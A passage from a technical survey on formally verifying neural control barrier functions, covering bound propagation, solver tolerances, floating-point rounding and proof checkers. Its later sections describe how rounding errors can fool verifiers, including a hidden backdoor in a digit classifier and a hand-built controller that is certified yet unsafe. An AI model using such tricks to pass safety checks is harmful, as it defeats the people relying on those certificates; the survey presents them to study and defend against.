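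Ren and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the zero level is regular, with no flat patches where B = 0 and no places where B touches zero without crossing it. The program could test most of this with the regions it has already found, by checking that w is never zero in any listed region and that B has opposite signs on the two sides of any facet where B is zero. The second check would catch the earlier example B(x) = −|x|.

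### Regions that dReal leaves undecided

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a "δ-sat" result in any region does not settle whether the barrier function is valid. They note that Z3 could decide every region exactly for polynomial systems, but in the experiments they used dReal for all three nonlinear systems, including Arch3 and Decay, which are polynomial. None of the 24 networks was left undecided, because the optimiser found a violation in each invalid one before dReal was needed.

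For other systems, "δ-sat" is easier to resolve than it is for a general network. The equation B = 0 generally prevents a search for violations with a margin, but within a linear region it is a single linear equation. The program can solve it for one coordinate and substitute the result everywhere else, which leaves only inequalities.

The program can then query dReal, with a tolerance smaller than ε, for a state where B rises at a rate of at least ε and every inequality of the region holds with a margin of ε. Any state that dReal returns is a genuine violation on the zero level. If dReal returns none, the program can retry with a smaller ε and repeat the original query with a smaller tolerance. A region remains undecided only if the highest rate of change of B on its part of the zero level is zero or too close to zero to resolve in the available computing time.

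## Bound propagation over boxes of states

Bound propagation divides the domain into cells, usually boxes, and computes bounds on B and Ḃ that hold everywhere in each cell. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the conditions hold, it splits the cell and tries again. Listing linear regions works only for piecewise-linear networks, but bound propagation also handles smooth units such as tanh. It also avoids having to list the regions that the zero level passes through, which can number in the hundreds of thousands.

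### Limits on the output

The simplest version, interval bound propagation, works through the network layer by layer. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, which is largest when the inputs with positive weights are at the top of their ranges and those with negative weights are at the bottom. ReLU and tanh never decrease, so the program only has to apply them to the two ends of the sum's range.

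Take B(x) = |x| − 1 = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) − 1 on the cell [−0.25, 1.25]. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 1.25 and the second's between 0 and 0.25, so B lies between −1 and 0.5. The upper bound of 0.5 exceeds the true maximum of 0.25 because it adds the largest outputs of the two units, which occur at opposite ends of the cell.

Linear bound propagation avoids this by limiting each unit with linear functions of x instead of constants. If the input z of a ReLU unit lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output is at least 0 and at most u(z − l)/(u − l), the straight line between the ends of its graph. In the example, the upper lines are (5/6)(x + 0.25) and (1/6)(1.25 − x). Adding them and subtracting 1 gives

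B(x) ≤ (2/3)x − 7/12,

which reaches 0.25 at x = 1.25, the true maximum. CROWN, a widely used algorithm, computes limits of this kind for networks with many layers.

### Limits on the Lie derivative

These bounds are enough for the initial-set and unsafe-set conditions, but the derivative condition also involves the gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of weight matrices and unit slopes. The program first finds each unit's input range to bound the unit's slope, then multiplies backwards from the output. The slope of a ReLU unit is known if its input keeps the same sign throughout the cell. If the sign can change, the program allows any slope in [0, 1].

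Let dx/dt = −x. On the cell [0.75, 1.25], B lies between −0.25 and 0.25, so it may be zero there. The first unit is active and the second inactive, so the gradient is 1 and the Lie derivative equals the velocity, which lies in [−1.25, −0.75]. The Lie derivative is therefore negative, which proves the derivative condition on this cell.

On the larger cell [−0.25, 1.25], both units can switch. The bounds are [−1, 1] for the gradient, [−1.25, 0.25] for the velocity, and [−1.25, 1.25] for their product, the Lie derivative. Because the upper bound on the product is positive, the check is inconclusive, although the true Lie derivative at the only state with B = 0 is −1. The program therefore splits the cell, say at 0.5. On [−0.25, 0.5], B is at most −0.25, so the derivative condition does not apply. On [0.5, 1.25], the gradient is 1 and the Lie derivative is at most −0.5, so the condition holds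 and no further splits are needed.

In several dimensions, the Lie derivative is a sum of products, and interval arithmetic bounds each product separately, without accounting for the variables they share. An example is a rotation with a slow inward drift, dx₁/dt = −0.1x₁ − x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₁ − 0.1x₂, with B = |x|² − 1. On the cell with x₁ between 0.7 and 0.8 and x₂ between 0.6 and 0.7, Ḃ = −0.2|x|² is at most −0.17. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of about 0.10, so the cell fails the check.

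The McCormick relaxation, a set of linear limits on a product, recovers most of the loss. If a is at most a₁ and v is at least v₀, then (a₁ − a)(v − v₀) ≥ 0, and therefore

av ≤ a₁v + av₀ − a₁v₀.

The opposite ends of the two ranges give a second upper limit, and the average of the two limits is also a valid upper limit. Using these averages cancels most of the linear terms in the sum and lowers the upper limit on Ḃ to about −0.16, so the cell passes without a split. Halving the cell's width cuts the error in this limit to about a quarter, but only halves the error of interval arithmetic.

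For a ReLU unit that can switch, linear bounds on the slope are no better than the constants 0 and 1. The slope of a tanh unit changes gradually, so linear bounds help more there. How much they help depends on how closely they follow the curve. *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing CROWN-based methods are too conservative and proposes tighter gradient bounds for tanh networks.

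### When splitting ends

Apart from rounding errors, the limits contain every true value, so a program that accepts a function only when every cell passes is sound. Whether a valid function eventually passes depends on its margin. A smooth network that satisfies the strict derivative condition on a closed and bounded domain has a margin m > 0, meaning that every state has |B| ≥ m or Ḃ ≤ −m. The same margin determines whether dReal can give a false alarm. Once the cells are small enough that the limits on B and Ḃ are off by less than m, every cell passes and splitting ends.

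ReLU networks do not always have this property. The three-unit network from earlier, which equals x between −2 and 2, is a valid barrier function if dx/dt = −1. But in any cell, however small, with x = 0 in its interior, two of the network's units can switch, so the program allows Ḃ to be as high as 1. The method is therefore incomplete even with unlimited time. Cutting the cell exactly at x = 0 can make this proof succeed, if the program then gives each unit a single slope on either side.

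The program would also split cells forever on an invalid function if it didn't look for violations. Suppose that Ḃ ≥ 0 throughout a cell and that B has opposite signs at two states in it. B is then zero somewhere on the segment between those states, and the derivative condition fails there. This proves the function invalid, even though the program never finds the exact state.

### Discrete time and random noise

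In discrete time, the condition compares B at successive states, so no gradient is needed. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, 2022) applies linear bounds to systems whose next state is F(x) plus random noise. Its function B is a probabilistic version of the barrier functions described so far. B is never negative, is at least 1 on the unsafe set and at most γ on the initial set, and its expected value rises by at most β per step. The probability of reaching the unsafe set within H steps is then at most γ + βH.

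The program treats F as an extra first layer of the network, which gives bounds on the next value of B that are linear in the state and the noise. It also divides the possible noise values into cells. The average of a linear function over a noise cell depends only on the cell's probability and the mean noise within it. For common distributions such as independent Gaussian noise, both have explicit formulas, so averaging adds no sampling error.

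Every network had three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units. The table compares the safety probabilities that Mathiesen and colleagues certified with these networks to the best they obtained from polynomials of degree up to 15.

| System | State variables | Network | Best polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 99.997% | 99.976% |
| Polynomial | 2 | 99.2% | 68.1% |
| Car | 3 | 87.0% | 0%, or out of memory |

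Training and certification took a few hours for each system, while the polynomial method took only minutes for the linear system. Loose bounds have a milder effect here than in continuous time, because they lower the certified probability instead of causing a rejection.

Mathiesen and colleagues set B to zero outside the domain, although their definition of safety counts leaving the domain as a failure. This leaves a gap when the noise is unbounded, because Gaussian noise, for example, can push the state out at any step. If the domain contains no unsafe states, B = 0 meets all their conditions with γ = β = 0 and certifies a safety probability of 100%, even though the state can leave. The certificate therefore bounds only the risk of reaching an unsafe state before leaving the domain. Setting B to 1 outside would count exits as failures.

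### Finding the zero level

In continuous time, the program must also find where the derivative condition applies. *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) covers the zero level of a ReLU network with boxes and checks the condition on each box. It bounds the dynamics with linear functions and keeps the bounds linear through the product with the gradient, where earlier methods used intervals. On several robot models, this raised the verified rate along the zero level by 20% and took less time in total. The proof still needs a rate of 100%, since a trajectory may cross B = 0 in any undecided box.

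Hu and colleagues assume that no unsafe state has B ≤ 0, and say that adding a positive constant C to B can always ensure this. But adding C moves the zero level, so the assumption is harmless only if the program checks the derivative condition for the shifted function. Suppose dx/dt = x(3/4 − |x|) and B = |x| − 1. The state moves inward at |x| = 1, so B satisfies the derivative condition. Adding C = 1/2 gives |x| − 1/2, which violates the condition because the state moves outward at |x| = 1/2.

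*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) avoids searching for the zero level. With the sign converted, it requires Ḃ + B ≤ 0 at every safe state with B ≤ 0, and B > 0 at every unsafe state. Along a trajectory that starts with B < 0, B can then approach zero but cannot reach it in finite time, so the weak inequality creates no soundness gap at B = 0.

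The cells are simplices (triangles in the plane, tetrahedra in space). A linear function takes its highest and lowest values at a cell's corners, and in four dimensions a simplex has five corners where a box has 16. The program replaces the dynamics with their tangent approximation at the cell's centre, plus bounds on the error. If a cell remains undecided, the program splits it at the midpoint of its longest edge. It also uses the opposite bounds to search for states that certainly violate the conditions.

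Kranzlmüller and colleagues cover the zero level with zonotopes, which are linear images of higher-dimensional cubes. Their program repeatedly splits the domain, discards pieces where B cannot be zero and trims the others. It then multiplies bounds on the gradient by bounds on the velocity, as in the one-dimensional example.

| Work | Limits on the dynamics | Where the rate condition applies | Control input | ReLU kinks |
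|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathiesen and colleagues | F as an extra layer | cells of the safe set | none, or already part of F | harmless, since there is no derivative |
| Hu and colleagues | linear functions | boxes covering B = 0 | formula for the best input | step function as the slope |
| Vertovec and colleagues | tangent plus error limits | safe cells where B may be ≤ 0 | formula for the best input | slope in [0, 1] if the sign can change |
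| Kranzlmüller and colleagues | exact if linear, otherwise intervals | zonotopes covering B = 0 | none | theorem requires a differentiable B |

Hu and colleagues' box checks are sound if their bounds allow for both slopes at a kink, even though Ren and colleagues object to the step function.

Neither Vertovec et al. nor Kranzlmüller et al. include a clause about the border of the domain. This matters for the cart-pole benchmark in Vertovec et al., in which a cart balances a pole. The safe set restricts only the cart's position, but the domain ends where the pole tilts by 30 degrees. If B ≤ 0 at a state with that tilt, the pole can fall past 30 degrees, outside the region that the program checked.

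### Inputs and corners

If an input can range from −U to U, the controller lowers B fastest by setting it to one end of that range. This reduces B's rate of change by |a|·U, where a is the component of ∇B · g for that input. Hu and colleagues use a formula for the best input instead of trying all 2ᵐ combinations of extreme values for m inputs. Over a cell, bound propagation gives only lower and upper bounds on a. A sound check must therefore use the smallest |a| within those bounds, and count no reduction from that input if a could be zero.

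The same conservative bounding can also handle corners. In the diamond example from Zhang and colleagues' 2023 paper, B = |x₁| + |x₂| − 1, and no single input works on both sides of the top corner. In a cell around that corner, the bounds on a are −1 and 1, so the controller's input cannot lower the upper bound on Ḃ. That bound stays at 5 or more, so the check correctly rejects the cell.

This works in general because, at a fixed state, the rate of B is linear in the gradient and in the input. Suppose that for every gradient in a closed and bounded convex set, some allowed input keeps the rate at or below zero. If the allowed inputs form a box, the minimax theorem guarantees that a single input does this for every gradient in the set. If the set contains the gradients of all the adjoining linear regions, that input works for all of them.

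However, the argument requires a single cell to cover all those gradients. Vertovec and colleagues' rule for ReLU counts a unit as active if its lowest input in the cell is exactly zero, and as inactive if its highest input is exactly zero. This is safe without a control input, because the cells on the two sides of a kink together check both slopes, but it can fail when there is a control input. Suppose |u| ≤ 6 in the diamond example and a cell boundary runs along x₁ = 0. To the right of this boundary u = −6 lowers B, and to the left u = 6 does, so the cells on both sides pass. The check accepts the diamond although no controller can keep the state inside it. Allowing every slope in [0, 1] whenever the unit's input range touches zero would fix this. The paper's experiments use tanh units, so the problem does not affect them.

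A second error in the paper does concern tanh networks. The printed formula for the best input always uses the lower limit on the input's effect, even when the true effect may be closer to zero. Suppose the limits are −1 and 1, the true value is 0, and the input lies between −1/2 and 1/2. The formula then implies that the controller can lower B at a rate of 1/2, when it cannot change B at all.

For a smooth network, the error shrinks as the cells get smaller, but the program stops splitting a cell once it passes. If the code follows the printed formula, the results for the two benchmarks with control inputs are not proofs. The code is public, so readers can check whether it does. The other four benchmarks have no control inputs and do not use the formula.

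### How far the method reaches

Vertovec and colleagues ran the following checks on a single consumer graphics card, and the program certified the whole domain in every case. The exponential and polynomial systems have the same dynamics as the benchmarks of those names in Kranzlmüller and colleagues' paper, but different unsafe sets.

| System | State variables | tanh units per layer | Cells examined | Time (seconds) | dReal (seconds) |
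|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 | 635 |
| Polynomial | 2 | 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 | 1,820 |
| Darboux | 2 | 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 | timeout |
| 2D-Control | 2 | 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 | not applicable |
| Obstacle | 3 | 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 | timeout |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 | not applicable |

dReal checked exactly the same networks, so this is a fairer comparison than most in this literature. It verified two of them but took more than 300 times as long. These networks are also much larger than the ones that earlier training loops had passed to SMT solvers.

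Two of the systems also appear in the work on enumerating linear regions. For Darboux, Zhang and colleagues' 2023 method took 620 seconds on a network with two layers of 512 ReLU units, and *SEEV* took 3.3 seconds on a network of that size. Bound propagation took 145 seconds on its tanh network, so it was faster than the 2023 method but slower than *SEEV*.

For the obstacle model with two layers of 64 units, the 2023 method took 11,749 seconds and bound propagation took 25 seconds. This overstates the difference between the methods, because the 2023 method also had to check that a suitable input exists, while Vertovec and colleagues fixed the rule for the aircraft's heading. They consider a direct comparison with ReLU methods meaningless because the networks differ. The timings are still a rough guide to what each approach can handle.

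The number of state variables limits bound propagation more than the number of units does. With the same network size, going from the three-variable obstacle model to the four-variable cart-pole multiplied the number of cells by about 120, although part of this increase must come from the harder dynamics. Enumeration has handled more state variables, six and eight, but only in narrow ReLU networks with at most 32 units per layer. The running time of enumeration depends on how many linear regions the zero level crosses, while that of bound propagation depends on how many cells are needed to make the bounds tight.

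The two approaches can also work together. Ren and colleagues use interval bounds to find which units might switch near the point where their walk begins, and linear programs for the exact calculation.

### Training for tight limits

Two networks that compute the same function can need very different numbers of cells. Suppose we add the terms 10 max(0, x + 3) and −10 max(0, x + 3) to |x| − 1. They cancel, but interval bound propagation treats them as independent. On the cell [0.75, 1.25], the bounds on B widen from ±0.25 to ±5.25. An ordinary training loss depends only on the function's values, so it does not penalize such terms.

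Mathiesen and colleagues therefore compute the loss from the worst value that the limits allow within a distance ε of each training sample. This favours networks with tight limits, which need fewer cells in the final check. That check is still necessary because the neighbourhoods of the samples may not cover the domain and the loss averages over random draws of the noise. Passing it means the same as it would for a network trained in any other way.

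Kranzlmüller and colleagues make the final check part of training. They compute the loss from bounds over the entire initial set, the entire unsafe set and the zonotopes that cover the zero level set. A loss of zero means that every bound has the right sign, with a small margin for the strict inequalities, so all three conditions hold. The proof depends only on these bounds, so anyone could reproduce it by computing them once on the finished network.

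Loose bounds can still prevent training from reaching zero loss. Kranzlmüller and colleagues trained a network with eight hidden units on a polynomial system with three state variables, ten times for each choice of cover. No run reached zero loss with one round of eight splits, but all ten did with two rounds, so the coarser cover had caused the failures, not the size of the network.

In their main experiments, all ten runs succeeded on each of 13 benchmarks with up to nine state variables. On the eight-variable benchmark, training and proof together averaged 1.0 second, compared with 47.7 seconds for Fossil, which succeeded in 80% of runs. The unsafe set of this benchmark now lies inside the domain, which corrects the problem in the older version. But eight of the 13 networks, including every one for more than three state variables, consist of a single linear layer, so those barrier functions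 are affine. The other five networks have at most ten hidden units, and the method was faster than Fossil on only two of them.

The benchmarks with three, five, seven and nine variables form one family, and a single function proves all four:

B(x) = −x₁ − 3.15x₂ − 0.935.

The barrier function is at most −0.005 on the initial set and at least 0.0025 on the unsafe set. In the box, x₁ increases at a rate of at least 0.976, and x₂ changes at the rate x₃, which is at least −0.3. The Lie derivative is therefore at most −0.976 + 0.945 = −0.031. The other variables affect the proof only through a small term in the rate of x₁, so the nine-variable benchmark is hardly more difficult than the three-variable one. Because x₁ rises so quickly, every trajectory leaves the box within about 0.62 time units, and the proof covers only the motion until then.

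## Rounding, tolerances and solver errors

Computers carry out most of these checks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after every operation. One rounding changes a number by at most about one part in 10¹⁶ in the 64-bit format, and about six parts in 10⁸ in the 32-bit format common in machine learning. If a program finds that Ḃ ≤ −m on the zero level, and its results are off by less than m, the derivative condition holds despite the rounding. But showing that m is large enough requires a bound on the total error.

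Suppose the whole-domain condition holds only up to an error τ, so that Ḃ + B is at most τ instead of at most zero. Then eᵗ(B − τ) never increases along a trajectory, so B cannot rise above τ. The system is still safe if B exceeds τ on the whole unsafe set. In the linear example, B = |x|² − 1 is at least 5/4 on the unsafe set, so even an error of 1 would be harmless. If the same function is divided by ten million, the error has to stay below about 10⁻⁷.

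### Tolerances in mixed-integer solvers

In the mixed-integer encoding, a binary variable *a* limits each ReLU unit's output to *u·a*, where *u* is an upper bound on that output. Solvers accept values of *a* that are close to a whole number. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* gives the solver's default tolerances as 10⁻⁵ for integrality and 10⁻⁶ for linear constraints. IBM's *integrality tolerance* and *feasibility tolerance* list the same defaults for its solver, CPLEX. If *u* is 10⁴, a solver accepts *a* = 10⁻⁵ as zero, but the unit can still output 0.1.

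The function B = |x| − 1 can be built from two units with bounds of ±10⁴. At x = 0.95, the second unit has input −0.95 and should output zero. If the solver accepts an output of 0.1 instead, it computes B as 0.05 rather than −0.05, and if 0.95 belongs to the initial set, it may report a false violation. With bounds of ±2, the false output is at most 0.00002. In a layer of 64 units with bounds of 10 and output weights of 1, the errors add up to at most 0.0064, so a condition that holds with a larger margin cannot produce a false violation in this way.

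Like dReal's δ, this tolerance adds solutions to the violation formula, so it mainly leads to unnecessary rejections. Evaluating B separately at the reported state exposes these rejections. According to Gurobi's *IntFeasTol*, users can tighten the tolerance to 10⁻⁹, but this may greatly increase running time. Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus* describes another setting that makes the solver look for solutions that remain nearly valid when a is rounded to 0 or 1, though it does not always succeed.

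A wrong answer of "infeasible" is more dangerous, because a barrier check treats it as a proof. Gurobi gives an example using an ordinary linear program whose optimum is about −4,497. Multiplying or dividing its columns by random factors only changes the units of the variables, so it should not affect the optimum. The solver still found the optimum, although with warnings, when the factors went up to 10⁷, but it reported that the problem was "infeasible or unbounded" when they went up to 10⁸. Gurobi does not consider this a bug, because a fixed tolerance means different things for numbers of different sizes. Tightening the tolerance may not help, since IBM warns that CPLEX may wrongly report a problem as infeasible if the tolerance is too low.

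The tolerance for optimality can also hide a violation. Suppose a program maximises Ḃ, and in some region

Ḃ = −0.005 + 10⁻⁶·v, with v between 0 and 10,000.

The true maximum is 0.005, but the default tolerance lets the solver ignore an improvement of 10⁻⁶ per unit of v, so it may stop at v = 0 and report −0.005. Apart from rounding, the reported maximum is too low by at most 10⁻⁶ times the combined range of the variables and constraint slacks. A margin larger than this bound covers the error, and keeping the variables and slacks small reduces the bound.

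Solver errors can also affect methods that list linear regions. These methods solve many linear programs, and if the solver incorrectly returns "infeasible" for one of them, a region can be left off the list and the derivative condition is not checked there. A method that finds regions by moving from one to the next may also miss all the regions beyond the missing one. Gurobi's example is not a barrier check, and there seem to be no published cases of a barrier function being accepted because of such an error.

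### Attacks on verified image classifiers

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, deliberately produced wrong proofs for image classifiers. They attacked MIPVerify, which uses the mixed-integer encoding and Gurobi to try to prove that a network gives the same label to every image within a small distance of a given one. They darkened a test image until MIPVerify could only just prove it safe, so that a further change in brightness of less than 10⁻⁷ made the proof fail. Then they used MIPVerify to find the nearby image closest to a wrong label, and changed its pixels at random by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷. These changes barely affect the exact scores, but they alter the rounding errors, which sometimes flipped the label.

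They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the same network, and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. They succeeded in 32 of 64 cases with a fast method for graphics cards that has larger rounding errors, but in only 8 of 64 with another method for the same cards. The random changes overcame leads of at most 0.00032 for the correct label.

Bound propagation withstood this attack better because its bounds are loose. CROWN could not prove any of the darkened digit images safe, so there were no false proofs to exploit. To get a false proof from CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to design a network in which one unit is always off in exact arithmetic, but only just. The unit's output is compared with a fixed score of 10⁻⁷, and rounding can raise it above that score and change the label. They point out that multiplying both scores by 10⁷ would make the error as large as an ordinary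 difference between scores. A margin of 0.001 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the network's weights.

The darkened images were not natural test images, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found violations around unaltered ones, within the distance the verifier had certified.

These attacks rely on a property that holds by a very small margin. Barrier functions normally have larger margins. Even the tight affine function that proves the benchmark family of Kranzlmüller and colleagues safe has a margin of 0.0025 on the unsafe set, while evaluating it in 32-bit arithmetic causes an error below 0.000001.

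Such a margin does not help against the attack in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021). The attack uses a network with a unit that computes ω + 1 − ω, where ω is at least 2⁵⁴. The correct result is 1, but 64-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds ω + 1 to ω, so the result is 0 unless the 1 comes last. The network adds the 1 last, but the solver inside MIPVerify does not. MIPVerify therefore wrongly concluded that the network gives every input the same label. It made this mistake with Gurobi, CPLEX and the open-source solver GLPK, in all 8,500 combinations of settings.

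A weight of 2⁵⁴ is easy to spot, so Zombori and colleagues spread it over 20 or 50 layers, where the weights average only about 6.5 or 2, respectively. The attack still worked almost every time. They then used the construction to hide a backdoor in a handwritten digit classifier. A slightly bright pixel in the top left corner of the image activates the backdoor. A very small change to the weights defeats this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible.

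### Rounding in the controller

An image classifier runs after verification, so rounding inside the network can cause a wrong label even if the verifier makes no mistake. A barrier function is often used only in the proof and not evaluated while the system runs. Rounding in deployment therefore matters mostly for the controller, where it acts like a disturbance of the input. Safety filters are an exception because they evaluate a control barrier function at every step.

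The trick with ω works there too. Let dx/dt = x + u, with the initial set |x| ≤ 1/2, the unsafe set |x| ≥ 3/2 and B = x² − 1. The controller is a small ReLU network,

u = ω − max(0, 2x + ω), with ω = 2⁵⁵.

In exact arithmetic the unit is always on and u = −2x, so the closed loop is dx/dt = −x, Ḃ is −2 on the zero level, and an exact check accepts B. But in 64-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers just above 2⁵⁵ are 8 apart, so for x between 0 and 3/2 the sum 2x + ω rounds to ω and the controller outputs zero. A trajectory from 1/2 grows like eᵗ and becomes unsafe after about 1.1 time units. The condition at x = 1 holds for input errors up to just under 1, but the rounding error there is 2. Training is very unlikely to produce such a controller, but a supplier who wanted an unsafe controller certified could write it by hand.

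*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes a related attack on image classifiers, in which Szász and colleagues (2025) built networks whose behaviour depends on the order of operations, mixed precision and other details of the software that runs them. A verifier that analyses only the weights can give a misleading answer about such a network, because the weights alone do not determine what the machine computes.

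Murray's own counterexamples involve ordinary trained networks. He studied a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that uses exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. It certifies an image if the top score exceeds every other score by more than L·ε, where L is a Lipschitz constant and ε is the permitted distance. Murray looked for pairs of inputs on either side of a point where the label changes, and found some for which the certifier had ruled out that change. The certified distances were far too small to matter in practice in 32-bit arithmetic, but some were large enough to matter in 16-bit arithmetic.

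His remedy adds a bound on the rounding error to the required lead. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by roughly the norm of its weight matrix and adds new error that grows with the number of inputs. The corrected certifier rejected every counterexample. The table shows its results on 10,000 test images per dataset in 32-bit arithmetic.

| Dataset | Certified assuming exact arithmetic | Certified allowing for rounding | Average increase in required lead |
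|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.7% | 95.5% | 4% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.7% | 82.2% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.1% | 18.9% | 109% |

With 16-bit arithmetic, it could not certify a single test image. These networks have 784 or 3,072 inputs and at least eight hidden layers, whereas the controllers in the barrier literature usually have fewer than ten inputs and only a few layers. As a rough estimate for a controller, if the output layer adds 64 terms whose absolute values sum to 100, the rounding error is at most about 0.0004 in 32-bit arithmetic and about 3 in 16-bit arithmetic. The controller in the example above could tolerate only the 32-bit error. Typical errors are much smaller than these limits because rounding errors partly cancel. Murray's theory covers ReLU but not tanh, whose software implementation adds further rounding errors.

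### Documented bugs

Programming errors are a different problem because their effects can be any size, so no margin is sure to absorb them. Gao and colleagues found one while building dReal. In a standard C library that shipped with a version of Ubuntu, the sine function returned a value above 10⁵³ for −2.437592 when the processor was set to round upwards. The correct value is about −0.65. Because dReal's enclosures depend on rounding in a chosen direction, such an error can make it discard a box that contains a violation. The fault was in the library, so nobody could have found it by reading dReal's own code.

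Z3's exact arithmetic removes the rounding but not the risk of a bug.

Wrong acceptances are hard to notice in neural-network verifiers because, when no tool can find a counterexample, nobody knows whether one exists. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this with networks trained to contain known counterexamples that standard search methods are unlikely to find. A verifier is wrong if it claims to prove a property that has one of these counterexamples. The benchmark revealed bugs in three established tools: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The yearly contest summarised in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) also included a version of the benchmark, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team.

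The networks in *SoundnessBench* are small and do not represent barrier functions. The benchmark therefore does not test the code for gradients and Lie derivatives, even though the derivative condition is the hardest part of a barrier check. A similar collection of invalid barrier functions, all of which a sound verifier must reject, would be easy to start. It could include x³ for dx/dt = 1, the diamond with no suitable input at its top corner, and the function with two nested diamonds as its zero level.

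### Safer arithmetic

Interval arithmetic can protect a verifier against its own rounding errors if it always rounds lower limits down and upper limits up. With three significant digits, 1/3 becomes the interval [0.333, 0.334], and three times that becomes [0.999, 1.01], which still contains the true value of 1. The slightly wider intervals may make a valid function with a tiny margin fail, but rounding cannot make an invalid one pass. This protection depends on the underlying library functions being correct, as the faulty sine shows.

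Outward rounding inside the verifier does not account for rounding in the deployed network. Jia and Rinard note that some bound-propagation tools account for both, but only for one way of computing the network. Running the network with a faster algorithm or on a lower-precision chip can invalidate the result. They recommend stating which implementations such tools cover. A barrier proof can account for rounding in the deployed controller by bounding the error and treating it as a disturbance on the control input when checking the derivative condition.

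Computing with exact fractions avoids rounding. Every floating-point weight is a fraction, and a ReLU network only adds, multiplies and compares, so a program can compute B exactly at any state whose coordinates are fractions. Jia and Rinard doubt that exact mixed-integer solvers would be fast enough for image classifiers. They add that every step before the solver would also have to be exact, and that the deployed network would still round. These objections matter less for barrier functions, whose networks are much smaller and often never deployed.

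A program can also let a fast solver find an answer in floating-point arithmetic and then check only that answer exactly. Take the earlier case where u ≤ −1 and −u ≤ 1/2 cannot both hold. The correct multipliers in Farkas' lemma are 1 and 1. Suppose that rounding makes the solver return 1 and 0.999999. The weighted sum of the inequalities is then

0.000001·u ≤ −0.5000005.

The left side is not exactly zero, but since u is at least −1/2, the left side is at least −0.0000005. The contradiction remains, and a few operations with fractions confirm it. This check needs finite limits on the variables, which a bounded domain and bounded inputs provide.

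### Proofs for a separate checker

dReal's proof generation applies the same idea to a whole search. Gao and colleagues record each step that leads to "unsat" as part of a logical proof. The proof uses two kinds of basic facts: that two smaller boxes cover a larger one, and that a certain box contains no solution. For the earlier search over [−2, 2] with B = x² − 1, the proof needs five splits and six boxes without a solution.

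A separate program checks these facts with simple rules and its own interval arithmetic, so a confirmed result no longer depends on the numerical methods that found it. If the program cannot confirm a fact, the solver must produce a more detailed proof. Proof length grows in proportion to the number of search steps, so a search with millions of boxes yields a proof with millions of entries. Gao and colleagues tested the approach on inequalities from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest packing of spheres, but did not test it on barrier functions. The proofs that could not be checked relied on facts about nonlinear functions that numerical methods establish easily but symbolic rules do not.

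Proof assistants go further by also checking the theorem that connects the conditions to safety. In Lean, every proof becomes a term that a small program, the kernel, checks against the formal definitions, so users can automate the search for a proof however they like. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) presents an open-source library of control theory built this way. The library follows earlier formal proofs of individual theorems in the assistants Rocq and Isabelle. According to the paper, VeriDrone, a project in Rocq, uses solvers such as Z3 for some of its proofs. Those proofs still depend on the solver being correct.

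*LLM2Cert* applies this approach to certificates themselves. A language model proposes them, and SMT solvers and Lean verify them. The paper also cites TorchLean, a project to formalise neural networks in Lean. A complete proof about a neural barrier function would need such a formalisation in some form.

A proof assistant could have caught some of the gaps described earlier. Nobody could prove in Lean that the weak condition Ḃ ≤ 0 on the zero level implies safety, because x³ is a counterexample. The proof that trajectories stay safe for all time would also fail without a clause about the border of the domain. But a proof assistant's kernel cannot check whether the formal statement describes the real system. The certifier that Murray got to give a wrong result had a machine-checked proof, but the theorem assumed that the network computes with exact real numbers. Murray formalised his own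 corrected theory in about 9,000 lines of Rocq, written largely by an AI coding tool. He reports that it took many rounds of checking by hand before the definitions matched what he meant.
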